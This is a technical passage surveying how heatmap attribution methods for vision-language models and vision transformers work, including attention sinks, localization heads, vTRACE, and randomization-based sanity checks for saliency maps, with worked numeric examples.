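In the language model, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The image tokens come before the question, so their content is the same whatever the user asks. The question only changes which image tokens the later tokens draw on. One-way attention also means that the weights that produced a word are in the previous token's row of the attention matrix. Some heatmaps use the word's own row instead, but that row helps to choose the next token.

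Other models, such as BLIP-2, compress the patches into a smaller, fixed number of image tokens. A heatmap then requires the extra step of multiplying the answer's attention to the image tokens by the image tokens' attention to the patches.

### Three causes of one answer

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) gives an example of how different causes combine to produce an answer. The picture shows a room with a ceiling fan and a sunlit window, and the question is what kind of light source the room has. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL named "a ceiling fan with integrated light fixture" as the primary light source, but the expected answer was the sun.

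The fan is in the image, the phrase "light source" is in the question, and "fixture" is a common word after "light" in any text about rooms. Suppose we hide the image or the question, leave the earlier words of the answer in place, and look at the probability of the next word. The numbers here are invented, but the pattern is typical of what one should expect:

| Word | Everything visible | Image blurred | Question hidden |
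|---|---|---|---|
| ceiling | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| fan | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| fixture | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| source | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

"Ceiling" depends on the image, and "source" depends on the question. The model can produce "fixture" without either, from the preceding words and the language patterns it has learned. "Fan" is harder to classify because it depends little on the image once the model has written "ceiling", but "ceiling" came from the image, which makes the image an indirect cause of "fan".

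Language habits can override the image. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, describe earlier research in which models relied on memorized patterns to count objects. Sengupta and colleagues tried to strengthen the image's influence by changing the attention weights on image tokens, but counting improved only modestly.

The image can also have too much influence. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how concrete a word is, on a scale from 1 to 5, while showing them a picture that should not affect the rating. For abstract words, Qwen2.5-VL's typical error compared with human ratings was 0.77 without an image and 1.07 with a retrieved photograph. The measured effect of removing an image also depends on what replaces it, so studies that use this method need to report the replacement. For concrete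 words, InternVL3's error was 1.07 with no image, 1.27 with a white image and 2.26 with random noise.

### Image tokens that attract attention whatever the word

Reading the attention weights is the quickest way to get a map for a word. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that such maps highlight some irrelevant patches at fixed positions, whose tokens they call visual attention sinks. In one picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave high weights to the same irrelevant patches for "knife" and "cup".

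A sink has extremely large values in a few entries of its vector. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are two of the 4,096 entries, the same two that stand out in the token marking the start of every text, a well-known sink in language models. Kang and colleagues divide the larger of the two by the root mean square of all entries and count the token as a sink if the result is at least 20. That single entry then accounts for about a tenth or more of the vector's squared length. The sinks lie mostly in the background, like the high-norm tokens in image encoders, but the shared entries suggest that the language model also helps produce them.

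When Kang and colleagues blocked the text tokens from attending to the sinks, the model's performance hardly changed, but blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it a lot. The sinks add little despite their high attention weights because their value vectors are small once multiplied by the output matrix.

Leaving the sinks out of the heatmap can mislead in another way. If a head puts 95% of its image attention on sinks, rescaling the remaining 5% produces a vivid map even though the head took almost nothing from the picture.

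Kang and colleagues also changed the model itself, moving 60% of the attention weight on sinks to the other image tokens. When they did this only in heads that attend mainly to informative parts of the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, rose from 50.0 to 53.7. When they did it in every head, the model could no longer answer and scored zero on three benchmarks. Attention to a sink may limit a head's effect on the output when the head has no useful information to add.

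### The right place and the wrong answer

Even after the effect of sinks is reduced, a model's attention can be concentrated on the right part of the image when its answer is wrong. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* using TextVQA, where the answer is text in the picture and a box marks its location. To reduce the effect of patches that attract attention whatever the question, they divided the attention for each question by the attention for a generic request to describe the image. They then divided the total inside the correct box by the average total for all boxes of that size. In four models, this ratio was above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for correct ones.

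The models had found the text but couldn't read it. When Zhang and colleagues added an enlarged crop of the correct box to the input, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the smallest texts rose from 39% to 70%. Crops chosen using the model's own attention raised accuracy on the whole dataset from 47.8% to 55.2%.

The ratio is an average and may partly reflect a general tendency to attend to writing when a question requires reading. The crops are stronger evidence that location wasn't the main problem. A heatmap that highlights the right sign doesn't show whether the model read it correctly.

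A model can also read the text in an image correctly and still give the wrong answer. *LookWise* (2026) describes a model that was asked which action is prohibited in a picture with a "SLOW DOWN" sign. The correct answer is "speeding", but when given a crop of the sign, the model answered "slow down". *LookWise* concludes that a model should crop only when it needs more detail, and uses the confidence of the model's first answer to decide whether to crop.

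### Three heads that find the object

Averaging all the heads of a language model gives a noisy map, but a few heads produce very clear ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, and Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found that three are enough to locate an object from a description. They call them localization heads and select them as follows:

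1. Take 1,000 pictures from RefCOCO, each with a phrase that describes one object. For every head above the first two layers, read the attention from the last token of the phrase to the image tokens.
2. Keep the heads whose weights on the image add up to at least a threshold, which is 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.
3. For each picture, mark the patches with above-average weight, group neighboring ones into clusters, and compute the spatial entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is cluster *i*'s share of the marked patches. List the ten heads with the lowest entropy.
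4. Choose the three heads that appear on these lists most often.

A single cluster has an entropy of 0, two equal clusters have 0.69, and 20 isolated patches have 3.0. The rule therefore favors heads that attend strongly to one compact region. It doesn't use object outlines, but the heads that appeared on the lists more often also overlapped better with those outlines, with a rank correlation above 0.7.

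Kang and colleagues draw a box by smoothing the three maps, adding them together and enclosing the bright area. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the box was correct for 87.2% of RefCOCO's validation phrases. The best earlier training-free method reached 65.0%, and Shikra-13B, a model trained to output boxes, reached 87.8%. The method worked on ten models, although the smallest were clearly weaker. Using five heads instead of three made the results worse on all ten.

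Using the same heads for every picture is important. When Kang and colleagues picked the three best heads separately for each picture, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 67.4%, because a compact map can be on the wrong object. Accuracy was 24% with only the attention threshold and 31% with only the entropy.

These numbers measure how well these heads localize the object, but the model may base its answer on other heads. In one failure, the phrase was "third from right" in a row of bananas, and the map covered both the third and the fourth. The map makes the error easier to understand, but it doesn't show whether the answer would change if one of the bananas were removed from the image.

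### Removal tests when the output is a sentence

With a classifier, a removal test hides regions and records the logit. A generative model may respond to the altered picture with a different sentence, which leaves no matching word to compare. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, reject removal tests for this reason. The usual solution is to keep the original answer and compute how probable the model finds it with the altered picture. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, score an answer of *n* tokens by the geometric mean of their probabilities:

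f = exp((1/n) · Σₜ log P(yₜ | altered input, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)).

Because the words are kept fixed, a test of a single word measures how much that word still depends on the image once the model has the earlier words. In the table above, blurring the image lowers the probability of "fan" only from 0.60 to 0.45, which leaves out the image's indirect influence on "fan" through "ceiling". A test of the whole answer includes that influence, because the drop in the probability of "ceiling" is part of the total.

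Researchers usually rescale the score so that the full input gives 1 and the fully altered input gives 0. This makes answers comparable but hides how much the image mattered. If blurring the whole image lowers *f* only from 0.80 to 0.78, the rescaled curve still falls from 1 to 0.

### GLIMPSE: gradient-weighted attention for a whole answer

GLIMPSE starts from the same product as TransMM, the attention map times its positive gradient, and adds weights for heads, layers and words. It needs one backward pass for each answer token.

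A head gets more weight if it attends strongly where the gradient is positive. A layer's weight is the size of its gradients multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. The model in Shen's tests has 64 layers, and with his settings the depth factor alone would give the last 20 layers 98% of the weight. GLIMPSE accumulates the weighted layers much as TransMM does and obtains a map for each word. It then averages these maps, giving a word more weight if the model was confident in it and if it is strongly connected to the question.

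Shen compared the maps from Qwen2.5-VL 32B with maps of where people looked for the answers to the same questions. In the removal tests, he hid or restored up to 30% of the patches, so their results cover only the most important regions.

| Map | Rank correlation with people | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | −0.01 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Raw attention | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
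| TransMM, all layers | −0.15 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| TransMM, last 12 layers | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| People's own maps | | 0.59 | 0.50 |

TransMM did much better when it skipped most of the layers, and GLIMPSE's correlation fell to −0.17 without the depth factor. The choice of layers therefore seems to matter more than anything else in the method. In the last row, people's maps predicted the effect of hiding patches better than any attribution method, although they contain no information about the model. This is perhaps partly because people mark solid areas, and hiding a solid area can do more damage than hiding scattered patches.

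GLIMPSE's word weights can hide a model's mistakes. In one of Shen's examples, the model listed the food on a table and included noodles that weren't there. Its confidence in "noodles" was low, so GLIMPSE gave the word little weight in the overall map. This makes the map look more sensible, but a user who wants to know why the model listed noodles needs the map for that word alone.

### Reading words off the image tokens

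Another group of methods uses neither attention nor gradients. A language model scores a possible next word by multiplying its final vector by a learned vector for that word. The logit lens applies this step to other positions or layers. Applied to the image tokens, it gives patch *i* the score

aᵢ = zᵢ · w,

where zᵢ is the image token's vector at the top of the language model and *w* is the vector for the word, say "fork".

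Li and colleagues noticed that such a map for "fork" also highlighted the plate when the model had just written "plate". Their Token Activation Map removes this overlap. It sets negative scores to zero, computes the same kind of map for every word in the question and the answer so far, and averages these maps, giving more weight to words related to "fork". It then multiplies this average by the factor *s* that makes it best fit the map for "fork", and subtracts the result from that map.

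Suppose that three patches show the plate, the fork and the table. The scores are (6, 8, 1) for "fork" and (9, 3, 1) for "plate", the only other word. The best fit is

s = (6·9 + 8·3 + 1·1) / (9² + 3² + 1²) = 79/91 ≈ 0.87.

Subtracting 0.87 times the second map gives (−1.8, 5.4, 0.1), and setting negative scores to zero leaves almost only the fork. A filter then removes isolated bright spots by sorting the nine scores in each 3 by 3 neighborhood and averaging them, with the most weight on the middle-ranked scores.

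When the image comes first, its tokens can't attend to any later word, so "plate" can't have caused the overlap by changing them. For the same reason, a word's map before subtraction is the same for every question and sentence, and it exists even for words the model never wrote. The maps for "plate" and "fork" are similar because of the image tokens and the two word vectors. The map for "fork" therefore shows where the image tokens resemble that word, which is weaker than showing that these patches made the model write it. The final vectors of the image tokens don't take part in the prediction, just as the final patch tokens don't in an image classifier that reads only the class token.

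In *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) change the method in two places. They compute a map for the original picture and for copies shrunk to 75% and 50% of its size, then average the three maps so that the result depends less on where the patch borders fall. For the subtraction, they compare the 50 most likely tokens at each earlier position with those for the current word. The more the two lists differ, the more weight the earlier word gets.

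This is roughly the opposite of Li and colleagues' weighting, which favors related words, yet it works better. The table shows results for Qwen2-VL-2B on captions for COCO photographs. For object words, the score is the map's overlap with the object's outline. For function words such as "is" and "the", it is the share of the image that stays dark in the map. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two.

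| Method | Object words | Function words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 5.7 | 96.5 | 10.8 |
| CAM (no subtraction) | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| Token Activation Map | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |
| New subtraction only | 27.1 | 91.4 | 41.8 |
| New subtraction and three sizes | 29.4 | 91.6 | 44.5 |

The new subtraction didn't improve the maps for objects. It made the maps for function words nearly empty, which suggests that it mostly removes a pattern common to all words. This improves the score, which is based on the assumption that function words don't depend on the image. But some do. For example, the choice between "is" and "are" after "there" can depend on how many dogs are in the picture.

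The full method had the highest combined score on all nine models that Liang and colleagues tested, and it took only 1.2 times as long as Token Activation Map. They also ran a removal test on object words, keeping the earlier words fixed. On Qwen2-VL-2B, hiding the 30% of the picture that the full method ranked highest lowered the log-probability of the word by 2.40, compared with 2.18 for Token Activation Map and 1.96 for the map without subtraction. These drops left the word with about 9%, 11% and 14% of its original probability, so even the simplest map contains useful information about what the model depends on.

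### vTRACE: following the evidence through the reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before the answer, which makes indirect causes more important. vTRACE, the method from *Tracing the Evidence*, was designed for such models. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the evidence is an officer's cap, whose patch ranks 164th of 176 by direct influence on the answer. Most of the patch's influence goes through words in the reasoning, such as "wearing" and "badge", and counting all of these paths moves it to second.

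vTRACE first builds a table W of direct influence between all pairs of tokens. When token *j* attends to token *i*, it receives *i*'s value vector after the output matrix. vTRACE subtracts the average of these vectors over all image tokens if *i* is an image token, or over the text of the question if *i* is a word in it. It measures how well the remainder, times the attention weight, aligns with the whole update that attention makes to token *j*. It keeps positive values and averages them over the layers.

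The next step adds up all paths. If a patch influences "badge" with a strength of 0.3, "badge" influences the answer with 0.5, and the patch also influences the answer directly with 0.05, the total is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20. For paths of every length, the total is

R = W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I,

after dividing W by its largest entry. The sum is finite because influence only runs forward in the sequence. A token's score combines its total influence on the answer with the influence that reaches it from earlier tokens and passes through.

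The last step puts image and text on a common scale. In a joint ranking, earlier methods often place answer options, punctuation and words of the question above the relevant patches. For a question about the number of dogs in a picture, two of them had no image patch among their top ten tokens. vTRACE hides the image, the question and both together, and records the drop in the log-probability of the response each time. If the drops are 30, 50 and 100, the image's share, by the Shapley value for two players, is

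½ · (30 + 100 − 50) = 40,

and the question's share is 60. If the image tokens' scores add up to 10 and the text tokens' scores to 90, vTRACE multiplies the image scores by 6, which gives 60 to 90, the same ratio as 40 to 60. In the dog example, seven of the top ten tokens were then image patches. The order within the image doesn't change.

Yuan and colleagues tested vTRACE on six visual reasoning benchmarks, mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B. They hid tokens in up to 20 steps, blurring image regions and replacing words with padding, and measured the probability of the original response. On MMStar, a benchmark whose questions require the image, vTRACE had a deletion score of 0.352 for the image alone, compared with 0.384 for AttnLRP (lower is better). When image and text were ranked together, vTRACE scored 0.180 and the next best method scored 0.204. The results were similar on a smaller Qwen model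 and on InternVL3.5-8B.

The table shows the averages over the benchmarks when they left out one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Image only, insertion | Image only, deletion | Image and text, insertion | Image and text, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vTRACE | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting averages | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
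| Without the common scale | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

Most of the gain comes from the indirect paths. Putting image and text on a common scale helps only a little, even though the scale and the test are both based on how much the response's probability drops when tokens are hidden.

Even when the balance between image and text is correct, a single patch can rank low although the image as a whole was decisive, because the image's share may be spread over hundreds of patches and the question's over only a few dozen words. Subtracting the average can also remove real evidence. If snow covers the entire picture and leads the model to write "winter", much of that evidence is the same in every patch, so the subtraction removes it from the scores.

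vTRACE is fast for a method that covers the whole response, with a typical time of 0.26 seconds. At about 3,000 tokens it used 31 GB of memory, compared with 87 GB for AttnLRP, which needs a backward pass for every token it explains.

### When only an API is available

All of these methods need the model's internal values, but a company that offers a model through an API usually returns only the text, sometimes with token probabilities. Without those internal values, users can only change the input and observe how the output changes.

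Zhang and colleagues' crop experiment works this way, and they also ran it on GPT-4o, without access to its attention. Adding an enlarged crop of the correct region raised the model's accuracy from 65.8% to 75.6% on the smallest texts, but only from 69.2% to 71.7% on large ones. This shows that the small size of the text was part of the problem.

ReAGent, one of the methods in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, scores individual tokens using only changes to the input. It repeatedly replaces some of the tokens and raises or lowers their scores depending on how the prediction changes. Its deletion score for the image on MMStar was 0.458, much worse than vTRACE's 0.352. ReAGent also needs the probability of a given response, but an API may report probabilities only for text the model has just written.

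If the model's probabilities are unavailable, one can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model names the ceiling fan in 18 of 20 runs with the original picture and in 6 of 20 with the fan blurred, the fan clearly matters. Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. Distinguishing 50% from 55% takes roughly 800 runs for each version of the picture, so mapping hundreds of patches is impractical, and testing a few large regions is more realistic. Including a blank picture and an unrelated one, as Jiang and colleagues did, also helps separate the effect of this image from the effect of having any image.

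Asking the model which part of the picture it used takes much less computation, but the reply is also generated text and has the same three causes. Yuan and colleagues cite research in which models were less likely to acknowledge subtle visual cues than explicit cues in the text, so the reply may leave out the image's influence, which is what the user is looking for.

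## Randomizing the weights and other sanity checks

An attribution method produces a heatmap for any network with the right structure, even one that has learned nothing. A simple test is therefore to replace the trained weights with random ones, compute the map again, and compare the two. If the map barely changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned.

### Random weights and random labels

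Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, developed this idea into two tests for convolutional networks. In the weight-randomization test, they started at the output and worked back toward the input, giving one more layer random weights at each step. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. In a second version of this test, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained.

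The label-randomization test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffles the labels of the training images and trains the same kind of network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has to memorize its training images and can only guess on new ones. If its maps look like those of a normally trained network, they reveal nothing about how images relate to labels.

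Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using four measures. Two were rank correlations of the maps' scores, one with the signs and one without. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of two images, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. As a control, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

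| Method | Result with random weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation (the gradient, with negative values set to zero at every ReLU on the way back) | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM (guided backpropagation times Grad-CAM) | Almost no change |

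Whether Integrated Gradients (third row) passes depends on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible in its maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights, but the rank correlation of the signed scores with the original ones fell to zero almost immediately. Grad-CAM's result is also less clear than the table suggests. Adebayo and colleagues count it as passing, but by SSIM its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

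The results with random labels were similar. Gradient maps changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. In another example, a network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its guided backpropagation maps with trained and random weights were practically indistinguishable, so a doctor could have taken either one for an explanation.

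### Why a failing map can look convincing

An edge detector highlights sharp transitions in a picture without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some attribution maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Objects have edges, so a map that traces edges usually seems to highlight the right thing.

They explain this with a very small network that applies one 3 by 3 filter everywhere, sets negative results to zero with a ReLU, and adds up the rest. Each pixel contributes to nine filter outputs, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights linking it to the outputs where the ReLU is active. Where the image is uniform, the same outputs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern of active outputs changes, and so does the gradient. This happens with both random and trained filters.

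Multiplying by the input has a similar effect. If we multiply a picture of a white digit on a black background by random numbers instead of the gradient, the product is still zero on the background and nonzero on the digit.

A vision transformer has no small filters that slide across the picture, so the first explanation doesn't apply directly. But it has a built-in patch grid, which can show up in gradient maps whatever the picture contains.

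### Rules that ignore the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf's *When Explanations Lie* (2019) gives a mathematical reason for some of the failures. It examines eight methods that replace the gradient with modified rules, including guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation. For all of them except DeepLIFT, the maps did not depend on the later layers' weights.

The argument applies to rules that pass on only positive contributions. Each step backward multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The class determines only the starting vector, so after many steps it affects the map's overall strength but not its pattern.

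Take a network with two units per layer, and suppose that every step backward uses the matrix

M = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6].

The explanation starts with all its relevance on the first unit for "cat" and on the second for "dog".

| Steps backward | "Cat" | "Dog" | Difference in the first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.09 |
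| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |

After five steps the difference is about 0.002, and the two maps are practically the same. Randomizing the top layer would change only the starting vector, so it would make just as little difference.

Matrices with both positive and negative entries don't have to behave this way. The basic rule of relevance propagation keeps negative contributions, so the proof is an argument against particular rules, not the whole approach. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) criticizes theories of these methods for describing known failures without predicting new ones.

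### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the weight-randomization test because of the images used. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so the maps for a trained network and for a random network that responds to the image at all may both highlight the digit. The two maps then agree because of the image rather than a flaw in the method. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of the same problem, because most show one object near the center.

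They therefore designed tasks where a trained network should rely on a particular part of the image that a random network wouldn't favor. In one task, they split the classes into two groups and joined a small ImageNet picture from each, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label was always that of the picture from the first group. A network trained on this task reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for the random one. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed.

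In another task, they added a shape to some of the digits and trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the change. The two networks' maps differed, and each highlighted the correct object.

The evidence is mostly example maps, and it doesn't cancel the earlier failures. A user with ordinary photographs still can't tell a trained network from a random one by its guided backpropagation map. But the evidence does show that the method's maps can depend on the model. This is compatible with the proof about later layers, because training also changes the early ones. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but they conclude that this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

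The type of data also affects the results of these checks. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed Integrated Gradients with and without multiplying by the input. On Inception, leaving out the multiplication roughly halved the SSIM between the maps before and after randomization, so the multiplication accounts for much of the method's apparent failure on the randomization test.

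On BERT, a transformer for text, the maps changed with or without the multiplication, and the median similarity was close to zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain that each word's score is a sum over the entries of its vector, where positive and negative values cancel. Patch scores in a vision transformer are often sums of the same kind, so they may behave more like word scores than single-pixel scores, but this would need a separate test.

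### Why less similarity isn't always better

Guided backpropagation and several relevance rules do badly when researchers rank methods by how much their maps change after the model's weights are randomized. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) tested methods differently, using 1,000 ImageNet images and three kinds of convolutional network. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and found that guided backpropagation and the relevance rules predicted the effect on the model much better than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients did.

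One cause is the similarity measure. For two windows A and B, SSIM is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the second factor is close to zero, and noise gets an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

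Another cause is the order of randomization. When only the top layers are randomized, the lower layers still detect the features they learned. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should give the lake a low score both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues randomized every layer of VGG-16 above layer 12 and found that the lake, skin and grass stayed unimportant.

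Strong features also tend to stay strong when the weights are randomized. Suppose one group of units has activations ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. According to a theorem in the paper, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one under random weights is at most about 3%.

Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer near the top of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones because most of the signal bypassed that layer. The relevance map also barely changed, which is correct because the model had barely changed.

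Binder and colleagues don't dispute that randomizing the weights should change an attribution map. They recommend using the test only to check whether the map changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to correct the ranking of methods. Their first version of the test averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, which removes much of the noise from gradient maps. It also randomizes the layers starting with the earliest, so that learned early features don't survive. Gradient methods did worse than before, while guided backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

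The second version doesn't compare maps directly. It sorts the scores of a map into bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin *i*. The test score is the relative increase in entropy after randomizing the whole network. If ξ rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. The idea is that a random network's map should be more disordered.

In this test, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, the reverse of the original finding. A purely random map ranked lower than in the original test, as it should, but not always last. No method ranked first for every combination of model and data.

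Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are, by checking that small disturbances leave the results unchanged and large ones change them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the entropy test scored between 0.55 and 0.74 and the original between 0.52 and 0.69. The entropy test was better in 12 of 16 comparisons, sometimes by very little, so the new rankings aren't much more trustworthy than the old ones. It does seem firm that every tested method's output changed to some degree, which means every method passed the yes-or-no version of the test.

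The entropy test also has a flaw that matters for transformers. If a method gives every patch the same score on a random network, all scores fall into one bin and the entropy is zero. The method then gets a test score of −1, the worst possible, even though a flat map is a sensible explanation of a network that has learned nothing.

### Randomizing a vision transformer

The image models in these studies were all convolutional or simpler. Some papers proposing a new method for transformers include a randomization test of it, but the strength of the evidence varies.

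In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) present the Hindered Transformer, a model in which patch tokens don't attend to each other. The class token is therefore a sum of contributions from single patches (though average pooling in some layers merges neighbors), and this sum gives a heatmap directly. The model is less accurate than DeiT-B, an ordinary vision transformer, scoring 75.0% on ImageNet compared with 81.1%.

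Jeanneret and colleagues randomized the model's weights from the classifier down and compared the new maps with the originals, using the absolute values of a rank correlation and a raw-score correlation. Both fell below 0.5 once the classifier was random, then leveled off. These results support the claim that the map depends on the weights, but not the researchers' stronger claim that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. They also cover only the built-in map, although the paper compares it with rollout and Grad-CAM in other tests.

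Liao, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer*, test their method, DAAM, which multiplies attention weights by value vectors, weights the result by its effect on the class score, and adds up the results across layers. They randomized the attention modules of DeiT-small in four stages and show in pictures, without similarity scores, that the maps degrade. This is enough to rule out that the maps ignore attention. But because they did not randomize the MLPs or the classifier, the test can't rule out that the maps ignore the classifier.

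For the more familiar methods, the formulas allow some predictions. These follow from the mathematics and are not measurements.

Rollout is the easiest case. In an untrained transformer, queries and keys are small random vectors, so all attention scores are close to zero and the softmax gives each of the *n* tokens a weight of about 1/n. Let U be the table in which every entry is exactly 1/n. Each layer's table, with half its weight on the skip connection, is then ½I + ½U. Since U · U = U, the product over L layers is

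R = 2⁻ᴸ · I + (1 − 2⁻ᴸ) · U.

For ViT-B/16, with 12 layers and 197 tokens, every patch scores (1 − 1/4096)/197, or about 0.0051, so the heatmap is flat. The skip connections add 1/4096 to the class token's own entry, which isn't part of the heatmap. A trained model's rollout map is not flat, so rollout should pass the sanity check when all the weights are random.

In practice, untrained attention is only roughly uniform, and how far it deviates depends on the size of the random weights. Standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.036 are both common choices. With 0.02, the attention scores in ViT-B/16 have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a patch one standard deviation above the average gets 1.8 times the weight of a patch one standard deviation below. With 0.036, the ratio is about 7. Both ratios are calculated as if the tokens were unrelated to each other. Researchers who report this test therefore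 need to state how they chose the random weights.

Rollout multiplies these small deviations by about ½ in layer 1, ¼ in layer 2, and 1/4096 in layer 12. The visible pattern therefore comes mostly from the lowest layers, where a token still consists largely of its own patch's pixels. Patches of similar color get similar weights there, so the pattern could trace regions of the picture. After the usual rescaling to the range 0 to 1, it would look as vivid as a real explanation.

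Rollout should do worse when only the top layers are random. In the earlier example with two layers and two patches, P1 scored 0.375 and P2 scored 0.245. If layer 2's attention becomes uniform, the scores are 0.408 and 0.175, so the order stays the same. With several uniform layers on top, the class token's row becomes nearly the average of all tokens' rows from the layers below. Rollout also multiplies tables without negative entries, so those rows tend to be similar already, for the same reason as in the cat and dog table. The map may change little until the lower layers are randomized too.

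Randomizing only the classifier does not change rollout or raw attention, since neither uses the classifier. Raw attention from layer 12 becomes nearly flat once that layer is randomized.

TransMM and Transformer Attribution also multiply tables without negative entries. But the gradient of the chosen logit enters every layer's table, not just the starting vector, so the proof about later layers doesn't imply that their maps are independent of the class. Randomizing the classifier should change these maps at the first step.

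AttnLRP's rules are all linear in the relevance they receive, and they keep negative contributions. Reversing the sign of the classifier's weights for a class would therefore reverse the sign of every score on the map. With random weights, the signed scores should be nearly uncorrelated with the original ones, but their absolute values may still be similar. A test that compares only absolute values could make AttnLRP look worse than it is, as happened with Integrated Gradients.

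### Does the map change with the class?

Randomizing the classifier is closely related to a much easier check, explaining a different class for the same image. Both replace the classifier weight vector used for the explanation, but randomization uses a random vector instead of another class's trained one. Rollout and raw attention fail both checks by construction.

An attribution method whose formula includes the class can still produce maps that look the same for different classes. Jo and colleagues found this when they compared Transformer Attribution maps for a model's top two classes.

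A fair check needs classes whose evidence lies in different places, as in the pairs of pictures Yona and Greenfeld made. Liao and colleagues used six photographs that DeiT-small had misclassified. In one, the model predicted a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, but the label was "hatchet". DAAM highlighted the dog for the predicted class and the hatchet for the labeled class. Six chosen examples can show that the highlighted region sometimes changes with the class, but not how often.

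### Does the sign match the effect?

A positive score should mean that a patch supports the class, so hiding the patch should lower the logit. If the logit rises instead, the sign is wrong. In 2022, Liu and colleagues proposed a check of this kind called the faithfulness violation test. It is particularly relevant to attention because attention weights are never negative.

The numbers in this example are invented. The class is "dog", and the last column gives the change in the logit when only that patch is hidden.

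| Patch | Rollout | A map with signs | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 0.5 | 1.1 | −1.2 |
| Cat | 0.3 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Wall | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |

Rollout has the wrong sign for the cat and the wall, while the signed map has the wrong sign only for the wall. Counting patches gives error rates of 67% for rollout and 33% for the signed map. Weighting each error by the size of the patch's effect gives 29% and 6%, which is fairer because a wrong sign hardly matters on a patch with almost no effect.

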